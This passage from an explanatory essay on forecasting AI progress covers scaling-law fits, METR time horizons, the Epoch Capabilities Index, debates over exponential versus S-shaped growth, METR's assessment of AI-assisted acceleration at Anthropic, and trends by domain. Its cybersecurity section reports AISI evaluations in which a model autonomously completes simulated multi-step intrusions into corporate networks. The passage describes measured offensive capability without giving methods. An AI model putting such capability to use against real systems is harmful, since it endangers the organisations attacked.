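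The task scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the losses differed. If one training set makes models better at predicting code but not conversations, those models will have a low loss on code but ordinary task scores, so they will look worse than other models with the same loss on code. The relation between loss and task performance therefore depends on both the training text and the text used to measure loss, and there is no obvious rule for choosing the latter.

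Whether a task shows a trend also depends on how the experiment is set up. Gadre's group and another group tested ten of the same tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho show three on which the trends differed. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, apparently because its models covered too small a range of losses. Among the 46 tasks, some of those without a trend might also show one over a wider range.

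### Three replies

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. As a model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of problems it solves rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Steady improvement on the steps looks like a breakthrough on whole problems. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing the metric can make some emergent abilities disappear, but Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work in which other breakthroughs remained.

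A smoother metric, such as accuracy per step, makes the trend easier to extend, but people usually want the whole problem solved, so forecasters have to convert their forecasts back to accuracy on whole problems. This conversion magnifies errors. If a problem takes ten independent steps, a forecast of 95% accuracy per step implies solving about 60% of problems, but if the true accuracy per step is 90%, the model will solve only about 35%.

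A second reply is that loss corresponds closely to ability when researchers hold the training data fixed. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with the same training data and the same loss had the same abilities, even when they differed in size, training settings, network design or the way they split text into tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found the same pattern on several simple tasks when they compared two network designs.

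This is good evidence for using loss to choose between designs, since a design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the corresponding abilities. It is much less useful for forecasting. If two models with a loss of 1.9 have equal abilities, we can't infer from that what a model with a loss of 1.8 will be able to do if nobody has built one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues make this distinction too. Their rule also fails when the training data change, and developers' spending on specialised data shows that they do change them.

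The third reply, from the same 2026 paper, is that scaling laws look unreliable at small scale because researchers tune small models too little. Tuning means trying different training settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each learning step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with 268 million, about eight times the largest in the fit. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

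Small models need so much tuning because few combinations work well for them. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. At these rates, 16 random tries at the smaller size give about the same chance of finding a good combination as 4 tries at the larger one, about 73%.

Careful tuning didn't make long extrapolations reliable. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs per size, the fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of the floor E varied widely. The data also couldn't settle whether the two designs, which differ in where the network rescales its signals, shared a floor. The trailing design would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. These results make scaling laws for loss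 more credible for moderate extrapolations, but they do little to show that performance on the irregular tasks can be predicted.

### Newer ways to extrapolate

Several groups have tried to improve the forecasts, or at least to estimate their uncertainty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network on 1.6 million artificial curves. Some fell smoothly, some had breaks where the slope changed, and some went down, up and down again. From the first part of a real curve, the network predicts a probability distribution for the rest, so it can give a wide range where the fitted formulas give a single line.

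Hu and colleagues instead trained a network on real curves of task performance, from 144 training runs with 66 tasks each. The network takes a model's task scores over the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of training. Its 80% prediction intervals were close to calibrated, containing 77.6% of the actual scores.

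*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) still uses a formula, but a much more flexible one that allows for several breaks and takes many inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and hyperparameters. It had the lowest error of the formulas compared on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks.

| Method | Held-out error | Comparison | How far beyond the fit |
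|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2.8% on image tasks, 1.9% on language tasks | 4.1% and 2.2% for the best ordinary formula | The later part of each curve, so the distance varies |
| Hu and colleagues | 2.0 percentage points | 3.6 points for the usual S-shaped curve | From the first fifth of a run to its end, and from models of up to 1 billion parameters to models of up to 12 billion |
| Caballero and colleagues | 0.4% on loss data from Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.7% for the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used | Held-out points in each data set, and ten times in several inputs at once on a toy problem |

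The errors in different rows are not comparable, because the methods predicted different things. An error of only 1.7% on a loss of 1.94 is 0.03, about a quarter of the gain in the worked example. The percentages in the first and third rows are approximate, because the researchers reported root mean squared errors in logarithms, which are close to proportional errors when small.

A flexible formula can fit past data well and still forecast badly, as the cost formula did. Caballero and colleagues partly address this risk by comparing their formula with three simplified versions that can approximate the same curves, given enough breaks. Their formula still did best on most tasks, so its advantage seems to come from having the right structure, such as a floor for each input, and not just from being able to fit more shapes.

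Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether to forecast task performance from the general loss or from past scores on the task. They trained a version of their network on the task scores alone. It achieved about 90% of the full network's improvement over the S-shaped curve, even though they gave the curve the true later loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Adding the average loss to the scores didn't help, while adding the probabilities of individual tokens provided the other 10%.

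On these tasks, a task's own early record predicted its later performance better than the average loss did. But the network had learned to extrapolate from such records by training on thousands of curves from many tasks. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 tasks from its training, it still predicted performance on them better than S-shaped curves fitted to those tasks. As with the errors of cost forecasts, data from many domains helped show how curves tend to behave, while the level and direction came from the task itself.

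The method needs results from the first fifth of a training run, so it can help a developer decide whether to finish training a model but can't forecast a model that nobody has started. Its average error was about 0.5 percentage points on a test of completing everyday descriptions and 5.3 points on the yes-or-no questions. All the tasks involved choosing among given answers, so the results might not hold for writing or long projects.

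None of these methods reliably predicts a sudden change far in advance. Lee and colleagues treat an unexpected break after a smooth decline as too difficult to predict, and they designed their network's training accordingly. Caballero and colleagues studied a toy problem in which a small network must learn whether the number of ones among 4 particular digits in a string of 40 is odd or even. The network makes no visible progress for hundreds of steps and then improves. Their formula predicted the improvement when each data point was averaged over more than 100 runs. But in a noiseless simulation, they found that the formula could extrapolate past a break only from points close enough to it. A developer with only a few expensive runs has much less data and doesn't know where the next break is.

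### Compute that the original laws leave out

N and D describe only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Two models with the same N and D have the same predicted loss, even if one then gets months of reinforcement learning and spends an hour computing each answer.

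Reasoning models depend on both reinforcement learning and inference-time compute, which a forecaster with only the 2022 formula could not have included. Caballero and colleagues report that their formula also extrapolates well for both, which suggests that the returns to each are regular enough to model in particular experiments. It doesn't give a general rule for how much pretraining compute each can replace, and the differences that Lourie, Hu and Cho found between test set-ups are a reason to recheck the fit for each new system.

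Someone who uses a pretraining scaling law to predict what a current system will do therefore needs a second assumption, about how much the later stages of training add. This assumption may be harder to justify than the first in fields such as law or medicine, where it is difficult to decide which answers to reward.

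## Trends fitted across released models

Forecasters can account for the later stages of training, without knowing how much they add, by testing finished models. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and better data all affect a released model's results, so a trend in those results includes every cause of progress but doesn't separate their effects. The two best-known such trends use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

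### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives the same software tasks to AIs and to professional engineers, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. The current set has 228 tasks in 79 families. As Nguyen and Fithian describe the procedure, engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then runs each AI on the tasks, usually several times, and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. If p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

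log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a − b × log₂ t.

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A better AI has a higher a, and each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by b. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which success and failure are equally likely, so log₂ t = a/b. The formula does not include the time the AI itself takes.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Task length doubles about 3.4 times between the 80% and 50% horizons, while the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. On such a curve, each doubling therefore cuts the odds by about a third, so the model would succeed at 60% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and at 40% of tasks twice as long.

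The curve is so gentle that small errors in success rates cause large errors in horizons. If the model's true success rate on five-hour tasks were 60% rather than 50%, its 50% horizon would be twice as long. The upper limit of METR's interval for this model was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from too little test data.

Repeated runs on the same task add little information compared with runs on new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

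### How separate benchmarks become one scale

The ECI has to compare models that may never have taken the same test. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

The slope s shows how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

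A made-up example, with every slope equal to 1, shows how the method links benchmarks. Model X scores 73% on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B. Its capability is therefore 1 unit above A's difficulty and equal to B's, so B is 1 unit harder than A. Model Y was tested only on A and scored 50%, while model Z was tested only on B and scored 73%. That makes Z 2 units more capable than Y, although they share no benchmark. The comparison depends entirely on X's results, which is one reason Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

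They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, which imply WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. A test this easy hardly separates the two models, but on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 3, GPT-4 would score 4% and GPT-5 would score 50%.

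The estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

One score per model also hides differences between fields, such as Claude's strength in software and weakness in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) suggests the weakness may be shrinking. On a version of the ECI built only from mathematics benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general score, a smaller gap than for earlier versions. If the gap is closing, Claude has been improving faster at mathematics than overall, and a forecast based only on the general trend would have missed this.

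Neither METR nor Ho and colleagues used release dates to estimate how good a model is, so their methods would not automatically produce the steady growth they found when they plotted their estimates against time.

### How fast, and since when

In January 2026, METR revised its task set and published doubling times for three periods. The growth columns below follow from them.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
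|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,000-fold |

All three rows come from the same measurements, but their three-year forecasts differ by a factor of about 100. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, gives the recent growth rate as about tenfold a year, or a doubling time of 110 days.

Choosing which period to fit is another reference class problem. If time horizons behave like the technology costs that Farmer and Lafond studied, a three-year forecast has an error variance of 3 + 9/2 = 7.5 units with two years of data and 3 + 9/7 = 4.3 with seven. The longer record is better if the rate of progress has stayed the same, but if the rate rose in 2024, it gives a precise estimate of an outdated trend.

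There is fair evidence that the rate of progress did rise. METR's first report suggested a faster trend from 2024, but with only six data points. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in their own series and found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain went from 0.35 to 0.69 units. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the twofold rise they had set as the threshold for a detection. When they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would have a Bayes factor of only 1/0.38, or 2.6. That is about 4 decibans, a little more evidence than one six from Good's suspect die.

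Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Three sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. The four measures share models and benchmarks, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

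METR's plot can't show whether the horizon is still doubling every 89 days, because it ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR reported only a lower bound. In a June 2026 text that 53AI reposted, Anthropic quotes METR's finding that this model could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. That bound is enough to refute a forecast of a low plateau.

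### Exponential or S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that had been the best of their time, up to November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

h = G / (1 + e^(−r(d − d₀))).

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date and G is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The inflection point d₀ is the date on which growth in hours per year is fastest. Ge and colleagues found that this date had already passed, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had written that an S-curve would put it far in the future. Their S-curve also fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential. The mean squared errors were 27 and 340 square minutes, so the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes.

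We can use the inflection date to estimate where the curve would plateau. At d = d₀, the formula gives h = G/2, so the ceiling is twice the curve's height on 6 June 2025. In early September 2025, the highest estimate so far in METR (2025) was about 2 hours 15 minutes. The curve rises throughout and stays close to the recent models, so it must have been below roughly that height in June, which puts its ceiling at no more than about four and a half hours.

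The best models soon passed that ceiling. Opus 4.5 was slightly above it in December 2025, although its wide confidence interval makes that result weak evidence on its own. METR then estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. These are at least 2.7 and 3.6 times the ceiling. METR's revised tasks explain little of the gap, since Opus 4.5's horizon on the new set was 5 hours 20 minutes, only 11% longer than on the old one.

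METR's original exponential, with a doubling time of seven months, would have taken the horizon from 2 hours 15 minutes in August 2025 to about 4 hours by February 2026, so both curves were too low by a factor of nearly three. The 89-day doubling time, published a week before Opus 4.6 came out, would have given about 9 hours. That was the best of the three forecasts, but one result isn't enough to show that growth is exponential or that 89 days is the right rate.

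An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would also fit. An S-curve grows at a rate of r(1 − h/G), where h is the horizon and G is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth at 16 hours would be less than 2% slower than an exponential with the same r, and METR's horizon estimates are too uncertain to detect that difference. The later results are therefore strong evidence against a plateau at four and a half hours, but little evidence for or against one at 1,000 hours.

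#### Why the close fit misled

METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which minimises proportional errors, while Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizon in minutes. Suppose a curve gives 16 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes, and 180 minutes for one with a horizon of 160. The second error is larger in minutes, at 20 compared with 12, but the first is about twelve times as large in logarithms. A curve fitted in minutes will therefore closely follow the last few models, which determine where it appears to bend. Comparing the two fits by their errors in minutes also favours the one fitted in minutes.

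Ge and colleagues also tried a more flexible exponential model, which could reproduce METR's simple exponential when one parameter was close to zero. If they had fitted it to minimise error in minutes, it could not have done noticeably worse than METR's curve. They instead fitted it to the success and failure of individual attempts, and its error in minutes was more than eight times as large as METR's. The differences in these errors therefore reflect what each model was fitted to, as well as the shape of the curve.

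Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters. They say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that warning holds up better than their own curve. They say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

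#### Growth from separate advances

Ge and colleagues also give a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat an AI's horizon as the product of two factors, the ability of the base model and the gain from training it to reason, each of which follows its own S-curve. An S-curve grows almost exponentially well before its inflection and is nearly flat well after it. The growth rate of a product of S-curves is therefore roughly proportional to the number that have not yet flattened. With three equal factors, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 times that of a single factor's early growth as each one passes its inflection.

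In this simple version growth can only slow down, but METR's doubling time became shorter after 2024. Ge and colleagues account for this by adding the second factor to their model only when reasoning models arrive. They estimate that the inflection for base models came in November 2024 and that the one for reasoning falls in June 2026, after which progress would level off without another advance of similar size.

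This version was harder to test than the single S-curve, because its forecasts stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026. As Ge and colleagues say, whether another such advance will come is a question for people with knowledge of the field. A curve fitted to past horizons includes the effect of earlier breakthroughs, but we can't use it to predict whether researchers are about to stop making them.

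### What equal steps mean

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that capability scales can rank models but don't justify claims about equal intervals. Arguments about whether progress is linear, exponential or levelling off rely on such claims, because they assume that equal steps on the vertical axis mean equal amounts of progress.

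The scale of Ho and colleagues is a good illustration. They found a steady gain of 0.55 units a year. Now replace each capability C with a new number K = e^C, and each difficulty D with M = e^D. Their formula becomes

score = K^s / (K^s + M^s),

which gives exactly the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark. The order of the models is also unchanged. But K grows by 73% a year, so progress that was linear has become exponential. No benchmark result could tell us which scale is right, because both imply the same results. Ho and colleagues' own conversion has a similar effect, since it turns their straight line into a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

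Time horizons don't fully avoid the problem, even though an hour is a real unit, because they have the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for it, the estimates changed most for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincided. The correction therefore changes our view of progress in the GPT-4 period much more than it changes the latest horizons.

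Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on these tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's plot may therefore track ability at software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the longest current tasks, which take about 30 hours. If longer tasks were hardly more difficult, a small gain in ability could lengthen the horizon dramatically.

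Some conclusions don't depend on the scale, for example that a 2026 model beats a 2024 model, or that an AI completes half of the tasks of a certain kind. A sudden doubling of speed on one scale is also a doubling on any other scale that is a smooth function f of the first. The speed on the new scale is f′(C) times the speed on the old one, and f′(C) is the same just before and just after the change, so it cancels from the ratio of the two speeds. The ratio between average speeds over several years before and after the change can depend on the scale, because f′(C) may change over those years.

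### A forecast that came due

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid most of these problems because anyone can check a percentage. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues in February 2025, predicted scores for early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an AI must fix.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" first compares six forecasting methods in a backtest on 38 language models. Some methods predict a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or training compute. Others first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into the score. These measures include the first principal component of several benchmarks and Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The paper's actual forecast uses release date to predict Elo and Elo to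 predict the score. This forecast is a narrow conclusion drawn from broad evidence, and it relies on the assumption that Elo can be converted into the benchmark score.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87% for the best AI systems and 54% for general models in a basic set-up. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best results at the start of 2026. The first forecast was about 6 points too high. That is a modest error for a forecast made a year ahead, although the failure rate was nearly 50% higher than predicted (19.1% rather than 13%). The second forecast was much too low, because models in simple set-ups had already passed 54% by a wide margin. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent advances in inference-time compute.

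The benchmark later proved to be a poor measure of the skill. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. An AI that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a score of 87% might have required some luck or memorised answers.

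The forecasters could not have found this limit by extending Elo ratings. They would have needed very narrow evidence, from reading the problems and checking the tests. The audit also makes the 80.9% result weaker evidence about the forecast's accuracy, since part of it may reflect problems the model had seen before.

### When the causes change

METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, raises a harder problem for extrapolation. METR researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewing staff, to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and, if so, how much of that was due to its own use of AI.

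The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the METR passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

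Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

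METR noted that 1.9 might be too high because the index uses tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's claim that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before assumes that a point on the index meant the same in 2024 as in 2026. If October 2025 was chosen as the dividing line because scores turned upwards there, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, for the same reason that Ho and colleagues' method found accelerations in data that had none.

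#### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the present speed-up. Taken literally, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because a company speeds up less than its individual researchers do if they spend part of their time waiting for experiments.

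AI probably did not cause the whole rise since October 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the unusually large jump in ECI with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's statement that its researchers made the relevant advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The essay suggests that more training compute was another likely factor. METR's view that AI's contribution has grown over time is consistent with this.

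According to Mother Jones, critics of the idea that AI progress will run away point out that recent gains came with huge inflows of money and computing power, which may not continue. METR's finding about compute doesn't refute this objection. If compute grew at the same rapid rate before and after October 2025, that growth can't explain why progress sped up, but it may still be necessary for both the old pace and the new one. Money also pays for researchers and training data, as well as training compute.

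The best evidence against a general acceleration comes from OpenAI, which published an analysis of its own progress later in November. It found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, although its staff used AI heavily and found it valuable. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's data as richer than what METR could publish. OpenAI and Anthropic buy from the same chip industry and follow much of the same research, so the difference suggests that the doubling reflects something particular to Anthropic or to how it measured progress. The two results may not be directly comparable, because each company measured its own models.

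#### From past to future

If the figure of 1.9 is correct, its implications for the next two years depend on what happens to its causes. The table shows three hypothetical cases, with progress measured in years at the pace before October 2025.

| What happens next | Progress in two years |
|---|---|
| Investment slows and halves the present pace | 1.9 years' worth |
| The present pace continues | 3.8 years' worth |
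| The pace goes on doubling every year | 8.2 years' worth |

The statistical interval matters less than the choice between these cases. If the pace stays constant, an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives 3.0 to 5.6 years' worth of progress, well inside the table's range. More benchmark results from the past year would narrow the interval, but we still wouldn't know which row to use.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up work on its successor. Her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation has a clear mechanism, unlike an extended trend line, but it assumes that each gain in AI's ability speeds up research at least as much as the last one did. A single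 measured doubling can't establish that. AI could, for example, take over most of the programming and leave researchers waiting for the same slow experiments.

Knowing what causes a trend can also give a reason to expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. A developer that uses 5% of its compute for reinforcement learning could increase that amount up to twentyfold without buying more chips, but one that already uses half can at most double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. METR's figures for Anthropic show no such slowdown by October 2026. Either Anthropic was not yet near this limit, or help from AI offset its effect.

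In Norton's terms, the facts that justified extending METR's trend were that compute kept growing and that enough new methods appeared to replace exhausted ones. When a new cause becomes important, such as AI's own contribution to AI progress, the past trend is weaker evidence about the future, however well the line fitted.

Facts about the new cause could make up for this. METR looked for limits in algorithms, compute and data that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible limits had changed several times during the study. This evidence would help most in choosing between the rows of the table, but the redactions force outside forecasters to rely largely on METR's judgement of it.

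## Measurements and forecasts within single domains

METR measures its time horizon on software tasks, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) tested this by estimating horizons in several other fields, mostly from published benchmark scores.

### Similar growth at different levels

In 2025, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve clicking through websites and desktop programs, but those horizons were growing about as fast. METR put these tasks about two years behind the other fields. That fits the growth rate, since a fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling.

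A forecaster with poor data on computer use could therefore have borrowed the growth rate from software, but not the level. Self-driving improved more slowly. METR estimated how far Tesla's system drives before the driver has to take over, converted the distance into time, and found a doubling time of about 20 months. That is 2.3-fold growth over two years, compared with 64-fold for a doubling time of four months.

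These estimates are rough. The Tesla data come from surveys and tracking apps, and METR thinks its rival Waymo is probably far ahead, so the trend describes Tesla's system better than it describes the field. For desktop tasks, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software. Some of the human times are also informal. METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on the mathematics problems.

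Physical tasks may be further behind than any of these. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The best model's software horizon at the time was nearly five hours.

A forecaster can use this pattern through partial pooling, taking the current level from the domain's own data and pooling only the growth rate across fields that seem to progress in similar ways. But computer use was the only field with short horizons in METR's main comparison for which it had a trend like software's, so we can't tell whether weak fields usually keep pace. METR also thinks people may tend to build benchmarks for fields that are about to improve. The benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

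Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) cover far more occupations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with relevant job experience. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The table shows some of the job families.

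| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Does success fall on longer tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | No clear effect |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | Yes |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | Yes |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | No clear effect |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | No clear effect |

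Purely physical work is excluded, so the 69% in the last row doesn't mean that language models can repair a boiler.

Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most job families, so here too success rates differ more in level than in growth. The best models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about 0.35 a year in log odds. The legal and repair families differ by 0.81 in log odds, or a little over two years' progress at that pace.

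Mertens and colleagues also found that the length of task completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's trend in software because success hardly depends on length in their data. Each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by about 8%, compared with about a third for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, so even a slight improvement corresponds to a large increase in length. They estimate that success falls four times as steeply with length in METR's data. At that steepness, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

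METR's comparison left out benchmarks on which doubling a task's length cut most models' odds of success by less than 22%, and would presumably have left out these tasks too. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. They expect rates of 88–97% on most of their tasks by 2030 if the recent pace continues, but call this an upper bound because growth in compute may slow.

It is unclear why length matters so little. The researchers calculate that errors in the reported task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain it. The form of the tasks may be partly why. Each one had to fit into a single prompt, and models were told to answer in at most 700 words, so a task that takes a worker two days may have lost much of what makes it long. Raters also judged the finished text, and a reader can miss mistakes that running the code would reveal.

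### Cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon for such tasks was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested later, were substantially above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

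The February estimate had looked fairly secure because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. This check shows that no one model determined the trend, but not whether the next models will follow it.

AISI can't tell how far above the trends the new models are. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with older models'. AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

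Evidence from software would have improved the slow estimate of November 2025 for cybersecurity. METR had already reported a possible doubling time of four months for software, and a forecaster who gave that figure some weight would have expected faster progress in cybersecurity. Averaging 1.5 doublings a year from the cyber data with 3 from software gives 2.25 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 5.3 months.

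The software trend would probably not have predicted the later jump in cybersecurity. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% time horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4.0 months. The model therefore departed from the trend much more clearly in cybersecurity than in software, although the pooled ECI also rose unusually far with its release.

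Changes between versions of the same model can also matter. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither network had active defenders, so using these results to forecast attacks on real companies requires a further assumption.

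### Research tasks inside AI companies

In cybersecurity, forecasts based on past measurements were too low. Forecasts of how well AI does research tasks at AI companies seem to have been too high when they were based on benchmarks. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, succeed at the work the company's researchers give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

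We can get rough time horizons from these figures by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing a METR-style curve through the two points for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

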